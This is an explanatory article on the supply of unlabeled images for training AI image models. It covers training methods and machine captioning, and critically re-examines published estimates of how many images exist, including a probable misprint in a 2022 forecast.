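# How many unlabeled images exist for training AI, and why their quality is hard to measure

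## Unlabeled images and the models trained on them

An unlabeled image is a picture that no one has annotated for training a computer model. Most holiday photographs on social media, product shots in online shops and satellite pictures are unlabeled. An image model is a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training it means feeding it pictures and adjusting the parameters until it does some task well. Early image models were trained on pictures that people had labeled by hand. Most large ones are now trained on unlabeled pictures, because people cannot label as many as developers want. How far developers can take this approach depends on how many unlabeled pictures exist and how many of them improve a model.

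### Labeled, weakly labeled and unlabeled pictures

ImageNet is the standard example of a labeled collection. Online workers checked its photographs against category names, so a photograph of a goldfish has the label "goldfish". The most widely used version has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

A weakly labeled image comes with text that somebody wrote for another purpose. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open dataset of about 104 million images, gives the example of a plant drawing with the web caption "31.3 A typical plant body contains three basic organs: roots, stems, and leaves". The caption names the main parts but omits the pink flower, the soil and the enlarged view of the root hairs, and it begins with a stray figure number. Much of the text used as weak labels is alt-text, the short description that a web page holds for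 readers who cannot see the image.

Other pictures have no useful text. YFCC100M is a collection of 100 million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and many of them have camera-generated titles like "20160716_113957.JPG". In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) kept only the photographs with a title or description in ordinary English, which left about 15 million.

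Researchers use these terms differently. Radford and colleagues pointed out that four groups had described closely related methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. Forecasts of the supply of images use "unlabeled" broadly, to include the plant drawing as well as the photograph with the camera's filename, because nobody captioned the drawing to train a model.

### Three kinds of training

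Self-supervised training uses only the pixels of an image, without any text. In Meta's DINO family of models, training uses two versions of the same network, a student and a teacher. The training program cuts two large crops and eight small ones from each picture, then adjusts the student so that its numerical summary of a small crop matches the teacher's summary of a large one. The student therefore learns to give a dog's ear nearly the same summary as the whole dog. In a second task, the program hides some patches of the picture from the student, which must match the teacher's output for those patches. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's earlier ones, so the teacher adds no outside knowledge. Another term in the objective spreads the summaries of different pictures apart, which discourages the network from giving every picture the same summary.

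*DINOv2* (2023) used 142 million images for training. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Its main dataset held 1.689 billion images, which they selected from about 17 billion public Instagram images. They noted that the method suits fields such as pathology and astronomy, where images often lack descriptions.

Contrastive image-text training needs a text for every picture. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that turns a text into a list of the same length. Training takes a batch of N pictures with their N texts and scores all N × N combinations by how similar the two lists are. It then raises the scores of the N true pairs and lowers those of the other N² − N. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step had a little over a billion wrong combinations.

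Radford and colleagues had first trained the model to predict each caption word by word. Predicting the caption's words in any order let the model learn to recognize ImageNet categories three times faster, and matching pictures with their captions was another four times more efficient. The text beside a web picture could be almost anything, so picking the right text from a batch is easier than guessing its wording. After training on 400 million pairs, CLIP equaled the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, an older standard network, without using any of ImageNet's labeled training pictures.

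Google DeepMind's successor, described in *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), used far more, with 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages. Training ran for 40 billion examples, so it used each image about four times on average. Forecasts of data supply define dataset size as the number of distinct images, which here is 10 billion.

Text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion, make pictures on request. Most are diffusion models. Training adds random noise to a picture, and the network learns to remove the noise using the picture's caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and a user's request. These models need text because captions connect requests to pictures. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a text-to-image model at Princeton from public collections that together hold 168 million pictures.

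The three kinds have begun to merge. SigLIP 2 adds the student-teacher and hidden-patch tasks of the DINO line for the last fifth of its training. Chat assistants that accept pictures are also changing. Developers have usually built them by attaching a pretrained image network, often a contrastive one, to a language model. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) reports that production models now also feed patches of the picture straight to the language model. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) found that pretraining the image network brought no benefit when total computation stayed the same. If developers stop pretraining it, pictures without text will lose one of their uses.

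In one test on pictures of documents, the prediction error of a model without a separate image network fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats (a unit of information) during training. Replacing the document with a uniform picture never raised the error by more than 0.11 nats, so nearly all the improvement came from predicting the language better rather than from using the picture.

### Captions written by machines

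A captioning model can write text for any picture, so a picture without text can gain it later. In 2021 CLIP's developers could find usable text for about 15 million of the photographs in YFCC100M. Five years later Zeng and colleagues put 98 million photographs from the same dataset into their training pool, because a model called Qwen3-VL had described each one in a paragraph. The training procedure in *Synthetic Captions for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Segmentation* (2025) discards the captions its pictures already had and uses only machine-written ones.

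In *MobileCLIP2*, Faghri, Vasu and colleagues at Apple (2025) measured the effect of such captions. They trained a small CLIP-type model on 12.8 million web images for about 20 passes, once with the web text alone and once with machine-written captions as well. They did this for samples from two web datasets, DataComp and DFN, which were filtered differently. The ImageNet score is the percentage of photographs for which the model picks the right category name without having trained on ImageNet's labels. Flickr30k tests how well the model matches photographs with sentences.

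| Pictures | Text | ImageNet | Flickr30k | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp sample | Web text | 44.6 | 42.4 | 40.1 |
| DataComp sample | Web text and machine captions | 51.9 | 71.8 | 47.8 |
| DFN sample | Web text | 49.9 | 48.5 | 43.5 |
| DFN sample | Web text and machine captions | 54.9 | 70.7 | 49.6 |

On the DataComp sample, the captions raised scores by about seven points on ImageNet and 29 on Flickr30k without adding any images. The ImageNet gain was larger than the gain from switching to the better-filtered sample.

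This process still involves human work. The captioning model learned from about two billion web pairs and then from 123,000 pictures with careful human captions. Faghri and colleagues also tried a captioner that had trained on different web pairs and skipped the second stage. In otherwise matched runs, that captioner led to a lower Flickr30k score than the first one (55.1 against 65.7) but a higher ImageNet score (54.6 against 51.1). Part of the large Flickr30k gain therefore probably comes from captions that imitate the style of the human ones.

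Machine captions now cover entire web datasets. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024) introduced a recaptioned set of a billion web images, and Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Let ViT Speak*, trained an image network on it for eight passes. After this stage, the smallest version of their network averaged 55.2 on 14 tests of image understanding, behind the 58.7 of a SigLIP 2 model of the same size that had trained on five times as many examples. The network reached 61.5 only after a short second stage on 39 million images with longer captions and higher resolution, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the captions from that of the resolution.

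Captioning also takes computing time. Aubin and colleagues used about 175,000 hours of graphics-processor time on their dataset, 79% of it on captions from four models. That is roughly five seconds for each image they kept. At the same rate, captioning the 10 billion images behind SigLIP 2 would take about 13 million processor-hours. A faster captioner would reduce this time, but Zeng and colleagues found that the choice of captioner made a substantial difference to the finished model.

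Caption length also matters. On a benchmark with short requests, the model scored 0.17 when trained only on long captions and 0.47 when trained only on short ones. When a language model first expanded the requests into paragraphs, the scores were 0.73 for long captions and 0.60 for short ones.

### Why developers want more pictures

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's error from the resources that went into it. For CLIP-type models, *Model Steering* (2025) uses the form

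E = α · C^β

where E is the error rate on ImageNet, C is compute (the number of arithmetic operations in the training run), and α and β are constants that come from the fit. Because β is negative, error falls as compute rises. Suppose, for illustration, that β is −0.2. Ten times the compute then cuts the error to 63% of what it was, and a further tenfold increase cuts it to 40%. Gains continue, but each costs ten times more than the one before.

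For each level of compute, the researchers tried datasets from 144 million to 624 million pairs and kept the lowest error, so this law describes a developer who always has a dataset of the right size.

The best dataset size grows with compute. The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so a developer with more compute can enlarge the model, the dataset or both. Researchers at DeepMind found that, for language models, it is best to enlarge both at the same rate. Compute then grows as the square of the dataset size, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times the data.

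Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) applied this rule to images as well as text in *Will we run out of data?*, a forecast from the research group Epoch AI. They also noted that the rule had changed recently. An earlier law had recommended five times the data for each tenfold increase in compute, or 25 times for a hundredfold increase.

The evidence for the rule is weaker for images. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which large image models kept improving with more data at the scale of billions of images, while small ones soon stopped. But a model doesn't always need more distinct images. Zeng and colleagues cut the number of distinct images in a text-to-image training run from about 88 million to 4.4 million, repeating them more often, and the score on a test of following detailed requests fell only from 85.56 to 84.67. Their models had 3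 billion parameters or fewer, and they left open whether the result holds for much larger ones.

Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (*Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, 2026) found cases in which training on fewer images gave better results. With a fixed training budget, models trained on a random 1.5% of a pool of 51 million satellite images scored about three percentage points higher than models trained on the full pool. On ImageNet, however, halving the pool lowered scores by more than four points at the larger budgets.

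A count of all existing images is therefore only a first step toward a forecast. Developers are limited by the usable stock, meaning the images that they can obtain, that do not repeat one another, and that improve a model. For text, Villalobos and colleagues estimated both a total and a high-quality part, which was little more than 1% of the total in their central figures. For images, they estimated only a total, between about 8 trillion and 23 trillion on the internet in 2022. They wrote that they did not understand how quality affects training on unlabeled images or how to recognize the good ones, and so "did not attempt to estimate it". The usable stock could be most of those trillions or a small fraction of them.

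## How the number of images has been estimated

Nobody has counted the world's images. Researchers estimate the total, or stock, by multiplying the number of images people produce in a year, the flow, by a number of years. Villalobos and colleagues used this method to estimate a stock of 8 trillion to 23 trillion images for 2022, combining a model based on activity on large internet platforms with one based on a photo-industry forecast. Readers can repeat most of their arithmetic from the published inputs, which reveals a probable misprint in the range and a figure for yearly photographs that is about a tenth of the one in the industry forecast.

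### From one year's images to a stock

Both models estimate growth in the same way. Villalobos and colleagues calculated the number of images produced each year by multiplying the world's population, the share of people who use the internet, and the average number of images each user produces. They took population from United Nations projections. For internet use, they fitted an S-shaped curve that rises from almost nothing in 1990 to 50% in 2018 and over 60% in 2022. They held the number of images per user constant because it varies with place, time and habit, and they considered it too hard to analyze.

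With output per user held constant, the stock depends only on one year's flow and on the history of internet use:

S = D × P / U

In the formula S = D × P/U, S is the stock of images in 2022, D is the number of images people produced that year, U is the number of internet users that year, and P is the sum of the number of users in each year up to and including 2022. For example, if a country had 1 million users in 2020, 2 million in 2021 and 4 million in 2022, P is 7 million and P/U is 1.75. If its users produced 100 million images in 2022, the formula gives a stock of 175 million.

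The worldwide P/U can be calculated from the published results. The industry-based model converts a flow of 50 billion to 200 billion images a year into a stock of 650 billion to 2.58 trillion, so P/U is about 13, and the stock equals about 13 years of output at the 2022 rate. One year's images therefore add roughly a thirteenth to the stock, which fits the paper's growth rate of 8.14% a year. The constants in the 2024 version of the paper give a P/U of about 11.

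Villalobos and colleagues checked the shape of their curve against the monthly number of posts on the discussion site Reddit. An S-curve multiplied by exponential growth fitted the posts better than either curve alone. However, Reddit posts are mostly text, and the check covered only how the total rises over time, not how many images each user produces or whether that number stays the same.

### Social apps and YouTube

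The platform model begins with YouTube. Villalobos and colleagues counted each second of video as one image and assumed that 10% to 50% of the hours contain usable pictures, because some videos show a still background throughout. They cited an upload rate of 500 hours a minute. That makes 263 million hours a year, or about 950 billion seconds, which would give 95 billion to 470 billion usable images. Their published estimate is only about 30% higher, at 120 billion to 620 billion. They probably used a rate of 650 hours a minute, which fits the published figures and is the midpoint between the 500 in their text and the 800 they considered possible in a footnote.

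The other part of the model covers pictures shared on Instagram, Snapchat, WhatsApp and Facebook. The investment firm Kleiner Perkins estimated in a report that people shared about 3.2 billion of these a day in 2015. Villalobos and colleagues extrapolated this to between 5 billion and 20 billion a day in 2022, then divided by 5 to 15 shares per picture because people often share the same picture many times, for example by forwarding a joke to several groups.

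Dividing the lowest daily figure by the most shares per picture gives about 120 billion distinct pictures a year, and dividing the highest by the fewest gives 1.5 trillion. The published range is narrower, from 170 billion to 1 trillion, because the two extremes seldom occur together. It seems to come from treating each input range as a log-normal distribution, in which a value at least twice the median is as likely as a value at most half the median. Combining the two ranges this way gives 174 billion to 1.02 trillion, almost exactly the published range.

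Adding the YouTube and social parts and multiplying by 13 gives a median stock of about 9.4 trillion images, with a 90% range of 4.9 trillion to 18 trillion. This closely matches the paper's figure of 9.48 trillion and its range of 5.02 trillion to 17.9 trillion, so any error in the platform estimate comes from its inputs or the multiplier. At the middle values, video supplies about 40% of the total, so many of the "images" are video frames that nobody saved as pictures.

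### The photo-industry forecast

The second model uses a forecast from a 2021 report by Ed Lee, director of Rise Above Research, a market research firm for the digital imaging industry. Villalobos and colleagues put the number of images in 2022 at between 50 billion and 200 billion and applied the same multiplier of 13. The median stock came to 1.28 trillion images, about a seventh of the platform estimate.

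Lee's actual figures were much higher. According to a summary of his June 2021 forecast by Mylio (2021), which makes software for organizing photographs, people took 1.12 trillion photographs in 2020, a year of lockdowns, and he expected them to take 1.4 trillion in 2021 and more than 1.6 trillion in 2023. His firm's previous forecast, reported in Imaging Insider's *Rise Above Research Estimates that 1.13 Trillion Photos Will Still be Taken* (2020), was similar, at 1.35 trillion for 2021. The middle of the range that Villalobos and colleagues used, 100 billion, is about a fourteenth of Lee's number for 2021.

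Villalobos and colleagues may not have seen the report itself. They noted that it was behind a paywall and that they had found the numbers on Photutorial, a website of photography statistics. Using this source may explain the gap. PetaPixel's *The Number of Photos Taken in 2025* (2025) lists another Photutorial figure, 136 billion photographs indexed by Google Images, which falls within the range of 50 billion to 200 billion. Villalobos and colleagues also called their figure a "stock" in the appendix, although they used it as one year's flow in the calculation. They may have taken a count of searchable images and multiplied it by 13 as if people produced that many every year, but nothing in the paper confirms which number they took from the site.

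### A probable misprint

The paper combines the two models in a table. In trillions of images, it has these values:

| Model | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | 9.48 | 5.02 to 17.9 |
| Industry forecast | 1.28 | 0.65 to 2.58 |
| Aggregate | 4.36 | 8.11 to 23 |

The bottom row cannot be right, because the median is below the lower end of its range. The lower end should probably be 0.811 trillion. It appears in the paper as 8.11e12 (8.11 × 10^12), and one wrong digit in the exponent would explain the error.

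Several calculations support this reading. In a log-normal distribution, the median is the square root of the product of the two ends of the range. With ends of 0.811 trillion and 23 trillion, that gives 4.32 trillion, within 1% of the published median. With 8.11 trillion as the lower end, it gives 13.7 trillion. That is higher than the median of either model, and a combination of two estimates ought to fall between them. The industry-based model's whole range also lies below 8.11 trillion, which would be a very odd lower end for an aggregate that gave that model any weight.

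A news summary of the paper, *Will We Have Enough Data?*, gives the supply as 10^12 to 10^13 images. The lower figure matches 0.811 trillion rounded to the nearest power of ten, whereas 8.11 trillion would round to 10^13. This is weaker evidence because the summary's writer may have read the numbers off a chart.

One passage suggests that the printed lower end of 8.11 trillion is correct. Villalobos and colleagues repeated that number in their list of key findings and described the stock as "three to four orders of magnitude larger" (1,000 to 10,000 times larger) than the largest training dataset, which held 3 billion images. The printed number fits this description because it is 2,700 times the size of that dataset, while 0.811 trillion is only 270 times its size. They may have based the description on the faulty number. If they did not, the error is somewhere else in the row, but no other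 single change makes the row agree with the two models above it.

Nobody seems to have pointed out the error publicly. When Epoch posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, commenters discussed machine-written text but not the interval. The paper lists a public repository for its code, so rerunning the model could settle the question.

If the lower end is 0.811 trillion, the 90% range spans a factor of 28 instead of 3. The upper end of 23 trillion also deserves some caution because it is higher than the upper end of either model. This suggests that the method of combining the models widened the range to reflect their disagreement, much of which comes from the industry-based model's low figure for yearly photographs.

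Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Will we run out of ML data?*, a short account on Epoch AI's website, that they had spent less time on the image models than on the text models and were less confident in them. They advised readers to take the image figures as lower bounds rather than accurate estimates.

### Later readings of the same forecast

Epoch AI revisited the number of images twice in 2024. Both times, its researchers cited the same report by Lee and did not use the range of 50 billion to 200 billion a year.

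The first was a new version of the paper in June 2024, which Epoch AI presented as an update of the 2022 analysis. The paper is about text, but a table in the main text lists a total for images. In an appendix, Villalobos and colleagues explained this estimate and argued that images would not change the conclusions much. They put the yearly number of photographs at "a couple trillion", assumed that this rate had lasted for ten years, and converted the images into text tokens at about 30 tokens each. That would make about 600 trillion tokens, but their table lists 300 trillion, which corresponds to 10 trillion images, or 1 trillion a year. In a footnote they wrote that their rate was consistent with about 100 pictures a year for the average person, but with 8 billion people that makes 0.8 trillion.

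Epoch AI, in an August 2024 report on whether AI training could keep growing until 2030, read Lee's figure as about 1 trillion images a year and concluded that the total stock was close to 10 trillion. Lee's forecast of 1.4 trillion for 2021 lies between the two 2024 readings, and the rate in the 2022 paper is the outlier.

Correcting it raises the 2022 estimate. With the multiplier of 13, a flow of 1 trillion photographs a year gives a stock of 13 trillion, and a flow of 2 trillion gives 26 trillion. The paper's figure was 1.28 trillion. The industry-based estimate is then higher than the platform-based one, when before it was far lower. The geometric mean of the two medians, a simple stand-in for the paper's method of combining them, rises from 3.5 trillion to 11 trillion with the smaller flow and 16 trillion with the larger.

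That supports the authors' advice to treat their figures as lower bounds, at least for the number of images that exist. But the two models count different things. The industry forecast covers every photograph people take, including those that never leave the phone, but excludes drawings, diagrams and other images made without a camera. The platform model covers pictures people shared, along with moments of video. Their agreement at around 10 trillion is therefore partly a coincidence.

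### Seconds of video

The 2022 model combines still images and seconds of video into a single total, while the 2024 work separates them. For August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the internet held about 10 trillion seconds of video in addition to the nearly 10 trillion images. The video figure comes from a sampling study that put YouTube at about 14 billion videos with a mean length of 615 seconds, or 8.6 trillion seconds in total.

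The upload rate supports this figure. At 500 hours a minute, YouTube gains about 950 billion seconds of video a year, or 9.5 trillion in ten years. The two calculations use different data and differ by only about 10%, so the length of video on YouTube is one of the better-supported quantities in this area. The video is less useful as a source of images than its length suggests, because consecutive seconds often look alike.

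The amount of video elsewhere is much less certain. YouTube accounts for about 7% of internet traffic, and Epoch AI's researchers interpreted this share in opposite ways within three months. In the June paper, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that a site's share of video resembles its share of traffic and scaled up the YouTube figure accordingly. Their table lists 1,350 trillion tokens of video, or 45 trillion seconds at 30 tokens a second. In the August report, Epoch AI treated 7% as a large share for one site and concluded that total video was probably not much greater than YouTube's.

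The June figure also contains an arithmetic error. A trillion seconds of video a year for ten years, at 30 tokens a second, makes 300 trillion tokens for YouTube, not the paper's 100 trillion. With the larger number, the same method would give about 140 trillion seconds of video for the whole internet. Estimates of all online video therefore run from about 10 trillion to 140 trillion seconds, depending on assumptions about the 93% of traffic that does not go to YouTube. The lower part of the range is more plausible because much of that traffic carries no video, and streaming services send the same films to millions of people.

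The August report's high estimate is 40 trillion images and seconds of video combined, twice its central estimate of about 20 trillion. Epoch AI used the high estimate to illustrate how much training data could exist by 2030. It added text, doubled the total to allow for growth, and then removed 80% for poor quality. The researchers based the 80% on FineWeb, a text dataset whose makers discarded about 85% of their tokens. So the 2024 work applies a quality discount to images, but the only evidence offered for the size of that discount comes from web text.

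### Images per user

The 2022 estimate extrapolates from one year's images to the total number by assuming that output per user has never changed, that people share each image 5 to 15 times, and that nobody deletes any pictures.

The first assumption, which holds sharing per user constant when adding up past years, conflicts with the authors' own figures. They started from 3.2 billion pictures shared per day in 2015. Under their model, the number of internet users rose about 1.6-fold by 2022, so constant sharing per user would give about 5.3 billion pictures a day that year. They used a range of 5 billion to 20 billion. The middle of that range, 10 billion, requires each user to share almost twice as many pictures as in 2015.

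If daily shares rose from 3.2 billion to 10 billion in seven years, they grew by about 18% a year. If they had always grown at that pace, the stock of shared pictures would equal only about six years of sharing at the current rate, instead of 13, so it would be a little less than half of the published estimate.

Photography as a whole shows the same pattern. Mylio reported that people took over 8.6 trillion photographs from 2010 to 2019, seven times as many as in the decade before. The model's measure of internet use, person-years online, about tripled between those decades. People therefore took more than twice as many photographs per person-year online in the later decade, as smartphones replaced cameras.

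Output per user could also jump. Villalobos and colleagues noted that manufacturers produced 7 billion image sensors in 2020, and that if all of them recorded continuously, they would produce 2 × 10^17 seconds of video in a year. That is more than a thousand times the highest estimate of the video now online, 140 trillion seconds. In 2022 they had already named self-driving cars as a possible source of an unprecedented amount of road video. Developers could therefore record more images, although hours of footage from a parked car would add little to a training set.

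### Shares per picture

Villalobos and colleagues gave no source for their figure of 5 to 15 shares per picture. Doubling that figure halves their estimate of the number of distinct shared pictures.

Industry totals set a rough limit on how many different pictures people share. At 10 billion shares a day, people share pictures 3.65 trillion times a year. Mylio (2022) cites Rise Above Research's estimate that people took 1.5 trillion photographs in 2022. If all the shared pictures were new photographs, people would share each one at least 2.4 times on average, and more if many photographs are never shared. The limit is loose because people also share screenshots, cartoons and old photographs.

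A second comparison uses the proportion of photographs that people share. The technology analyst Benedict Evans tried to estimate this in *How many pictures?* (2015) but found no solid data. He thought that people might take two to ten times as many photographs as they share, though he suspected that Apple and Google knew more. If people take 1.5 trillion photographs a year, his guess implies that they share 150 billion to 750 billion, compared with 170 billion to 1 trillion in the platform model. The two ranges overlap well, but both are guesses and are wide enough to overlap with many others.

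### Deletion

The formula adds up all the pictures people have ever produced, including those that no longer exist. Most pictures on Snapchat, one of the four apps in the platform model, disappear after the recipient has seen them, but the model still counts them.

For photographs in general, there are estimates of both how many people have taken and how many they still keep. Mylio's figures add up to about 13.8 trillion photographs taken from 2000 to 2022, or roughly nine years of output at the 2022 rate. According to the same company, Rise Above Research estimated that almost 9 trillion distinct photographs were in storage in 2022, or six years of output, and about 16 trillion including backup copies. The total taken equals nine years of output rather than the model's 13 because output per person has risen. The lower number in storage suggests that people have lost or deleted about a third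 of the photographs they took.

The ratio of photos in storage to photos taken each year has been fairly steady in the firm's reports. The Dead Pixels Society's *Rise Above Research estimates 1.6 trillion photos will be taken in 2023* (2023) gives nearly 10 trillion photos in storage for that year, again about six times the number taken. The number in storage had risen by about a trillion in a year when people took 1.6 trillion, which implies that people deleted some. The rate of deletion is only approximate, because these are rounded numbers from a single firm whose methods are not public.

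The choice of multiplier affects the estimate about as much as the yearly flow does. The next table shows the stock of photographs, in trillions, for several yearly flows. The multipliers are six, the ratio in the industry's storage figures; ten, the assumption in Epoch AI's 2024 work; and 13, the ratio in the 2022 model.

| Photographs a year | Six years' output | Ten years' output | Thirteen years' output |
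|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 trillion (middle of the 2022 paper's range) | 0.6 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 1 trillion | 6 | 10 | 13 |
| 1.5 trillion (industry estimate for 2022) | 9 | 15 | 19.5 |
| 2 trillion | 12 | 20 | 26 |

Epoch AI's 2024 figure of 10 trillion images is close to the 9 trillion in storage, partly because two errors offset each other. The estimate assumes 1 trillion new images a year, which is too low for recent years, and ten years of constant output, which is too long. The platform model's figure of 9.48 trillion is also close, but it includes several trillion seconds of video and shared pictures that no longer exist.

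### Newer figures

More recent counts come from the photo industry and from websites that collect its statistics. In June 2025 PetaPixel reported Photutorial's estimates of 2.1 trillion photographs taken in 2025 and 14.3 trillion in existence, about seven times as many. The Dead Pixels Society's *Rise Above Research estimates more than 2.5 trillion images will be taken* reports that the research firm expects the yearly figure to reach 2.5 trillion in 2029. If the ratio stayed the same, the total would then pass 17 trillion.

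Photutorial draws on the same industry forecasts as the others, so its numbers are not independent of theirs. In byThom's *The Numbers Don't Add Up*, Thom Hogan, who writes about cameras, found that the figures in an earlier edition contradicted one another. The site gave 12.4 trillion photographs for all of history and about 12 trillion for 2013 to 2023 alone, which would leave only some 0.3 trillion for everything before 2013. It also gave 1.2 trillion photographs for 2021, while one of its sources gave 1.12 trillion. Hogan complained that other websites repeat these numbers without checking them.

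Epoch AI's image counts of 2022 and 2024, Mylio's articles and at least part of Photutorial's page all draw on Rise Above Research's forecasts. Their agreement on a stock of around 10 trillion photographs in the early 2020s therefore rests largely on one firm's estimates and is weaker evidence than it appears. The platform model is the only estimate here built from other data, and its range of 5 trillion to 18 trillion depends on how many times each picture is shared, which nobody has measured.

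## Images taken, stored, published and obtainable

Most of the trillions of pictures in these estimates are on private phones and in private accounts, where developers cannot collect them. The table shows how widely five counts differ, though writers on data supply sometimes treat them as interchangeable.

| What the count covers | Recent figure | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs taken in a year | About 2 trillion (2025) | Rise Above Research's forecasts; Photutorial's extrapolation |
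| Photographs saved | Over 12 trillion (2025) | Rise Above Research |
| Pictures shared | About 14 billion a day, or 5 trillion a year (2024) | Photutorial's extrapolation from 2013 data |
| Images in a search engine's index | 136 billion (Google, 2023); 79 billion (TinEye, 2026) | Photutorial's estimate; a third-party directory |
| Images one developer can obtain | No overall figure; Google DeepMind trained on 10 billion and Meta drew on 17 billion | The developers' own papers |

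Photutorial estimates that 14.3 trillion photographs exist, 105 times its estimate for images on Google. A forecaster's choice between these two starting counts therefore makes a bigger difference than the whole range of the 2022 forecast, which spans a factor of 28 if its lower end contains the misprint.

### Photographs taken in a year

The figure of 2.1 trillion photographs for 2025 is a prediction by Matic Broz, the photographer who compiles Photutorial. He says the number normally grows by 6% to 8% a year. Rise Above Research, whose forecasts he partly relies on, gives somewhat lower numbers. It put 2023 at 1.6 trillion, against 1.81 trillion in Broz's table, and according to The Dead Pixels Society it expects linear growth to more than 2.5 trillion in 2029. That would mean about 1.9 trillion in 2025.

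Rise Above Research sells its full forecasts and releases short summaries with a few totals. Websites repeat the totals but leave out qualifications. Broz gives a US figure of 20.2 photographs per person a day and explains, well down the page, that it covers only people who actively take photographs. His summary at the top and PetaPixel's article both say that the average American takes 20 a day. At that rate, about 340 million Americans would take nearly 7 billion a day, more than the 5.3 billion he gives for the whole world.

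Phone and app companies have released a few counts. In PetaPixel's *How and Why Apple Built Its New Square Center Stage Front iPhone* (2025), Apple's vice president for cameras, Jon McCormack, said people took around 500 billion selfies on iPhones in 2024, a quarter of Broz's total for that year. In a poll that Broz cites, people aged 18 to 24 said a third of the photographs they take are selfies. If that held for all iPhone owners, they would have taken 1.5 trillion photographs, leaving less than half a trillion for every other phone and camera. iPhone owners may take an unusual number of selfies, but Broz's total may also be too low.

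Snap (2026) reported that Snapchat users created nearly 2 trillion Snaps in 2025. A Snap is a photo or short video taken in the app, usually to send to a friend. If the industry figures included all of these, the rest of the world's photography would come to about 0.1 trillion pictures, so the figures must leave out most of what people photograph inside apps and never save. Two trillion is therefore a reasonable estimate of ordinary photographs, though probably low, and a poor estimate of everything that phone cameras record.

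### Photographs saved

Rise Above Research also produced the figure of over 11 trillion saved photographs for 2024, which Pageau reported in *Rise Above Research estimates more 2.3 trillion images to be taken worldwide*. A year later the firm raised it to over 12 trillion. Its 2022 forecast had separated distinct photographs from backup copies, which nearly doubled the total. The later summaries give a single number, with no indication of whether it includes backups. It probably excludes them, because it continues the series of distinct photographs, which rose by about a trillion a year from nearly 9 trillion in 2022.

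Broz's figure of 14.3 trillion is higher because it seems to count every photograph ever taken, including those since deleted. An earlier edition of his page gave 12.4 trillion for all of history, and adding the 1.94 trillion in his table for 2024 gives 14.3 trillion. His forecast of at least 30 trillion by 2030 also matches a running total with no deletions. But 14.3 trillion is too low for a running total, because his own yearly figures for 2013 to 2024 add up to 15.4 trillion. That sum leaves out earlier digital photographs and the 2.5 trillion to 3.5 trillion that Evans reported for film.

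Google's figures for Google Photos, its storage service, give a partial check on estimates of how many photos people take. In November 2020 Google said that the service held more than 4 trillion photos and that users uploaded 28 billion photos and videos a week. That rate comes to 1.46 trillion a year, more than the 1.12 trillion photos that Rise Above Research estimated people took in all of 2020. Uploads include videos, screenshots, old pictures and photos received from other people, so the same photo can be uploaded from a dozen accounts.

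Google reported that by May 2025 Google Photos held over 9 trillion photos and videos and had more than 1.5 billion monthly users. That is about 6,000 items per monthly user. At the 2020 upload rate, the service would have gained about 6.6 trillion items since then, but it gained about 5 trillion. Google ended unlimited free storage in June 2021, which may have slowed uploads, and users also delete pictures.

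Google's nine trillion items equal three-quarters of Rise Above Research's total for the whole world. The remaining quarter seems too small to cover hard drives, other cloud services and nearly everyone in China, which blocks Google. Either many of Google's items are videos and copies, or the world total is too low, and we can't tell from the public figures which is true. Google's number is the more reliable count of stored items, but it doesn't measure distinct photographs.

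### Pictures shared

Social platforms seldom publish such totals. Broz explains on the page that he extrapolated Photutorial's figure of 14 billion images shared a day from 2013 statistics. He assigns 6.9 billion to WhatsApp, 3.8 billion to Snapchat, 2.1 billion to Facebook and 1.3 billion to Instagram. He starts from 27,800 Instagram images a minute in 2013, or 40 million a day, so he assumes that Instagram's volume has grown more than thirtyfold. He assumes almost no growth for Flickr.

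Company statements give some support, although most are old. WhatsApp reported 4.5 billion photos a day in July 2017 (Android Police, 2017), more than the 3.2 billion a day that Kleiner Perkins had estimated for four apps in 2015. For 2015, Evans added up the platforms' own statements and arrived at 2 trillion or more shared photos, while the Kleiner Perkins figure comes to about 1.2 trillion. Deloitte predicted 1.875 trillion for 2016 in *3.5 million photos shared every minute in 2016* (2016). Even at that time, when the platforms released more numbers, estimates differed by almost a factor of two.

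People share 14 billion images a day, or about 5 trillion a year, which is more than twice the number of photographs they take. The total includes repeated shares of the same picture, as well as screenshots and memes.

Most of this sharing is private. Snap is unusual in publishing figures for both public and total use. In *Fourth quarter revenue increased 14% year-over-year to $1,557 million*, the company said that users, creators and media partners shared more than one billion Snaps publicly each month at the end of 2024. At the 2025 rate of 5.5 billion Snaps a day, users create about 167 billion a month, so the public share is around 0.6%. This is approximate because the two figures come from different years, and it does not carry over to other platforms because Snapchat is more private than Instagram.

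### Images in a search engine's index

Google last announced the size of its image index at a press event in 2010. The company said the index held 250 million images at its launch in 2001, 1 billion in 2005 and 10 billion in July 2010 (Weintraub, 2010, *Google event*). *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation* (Kellett, 2026), a history the company published in July 2026 for the service's 25th birthday, gives no index size.

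Search engines' early image counts were partly advertising. The day after Yahoo announced an index of 1.6 billion images, Google raised the count on its image search home page from 1.3 billion to 2.2 billion. Search Engine Watch's *Google Posts New Total Size Number for Google Images* called both companies' numbers "just claims" that had more to do with bragging rights.

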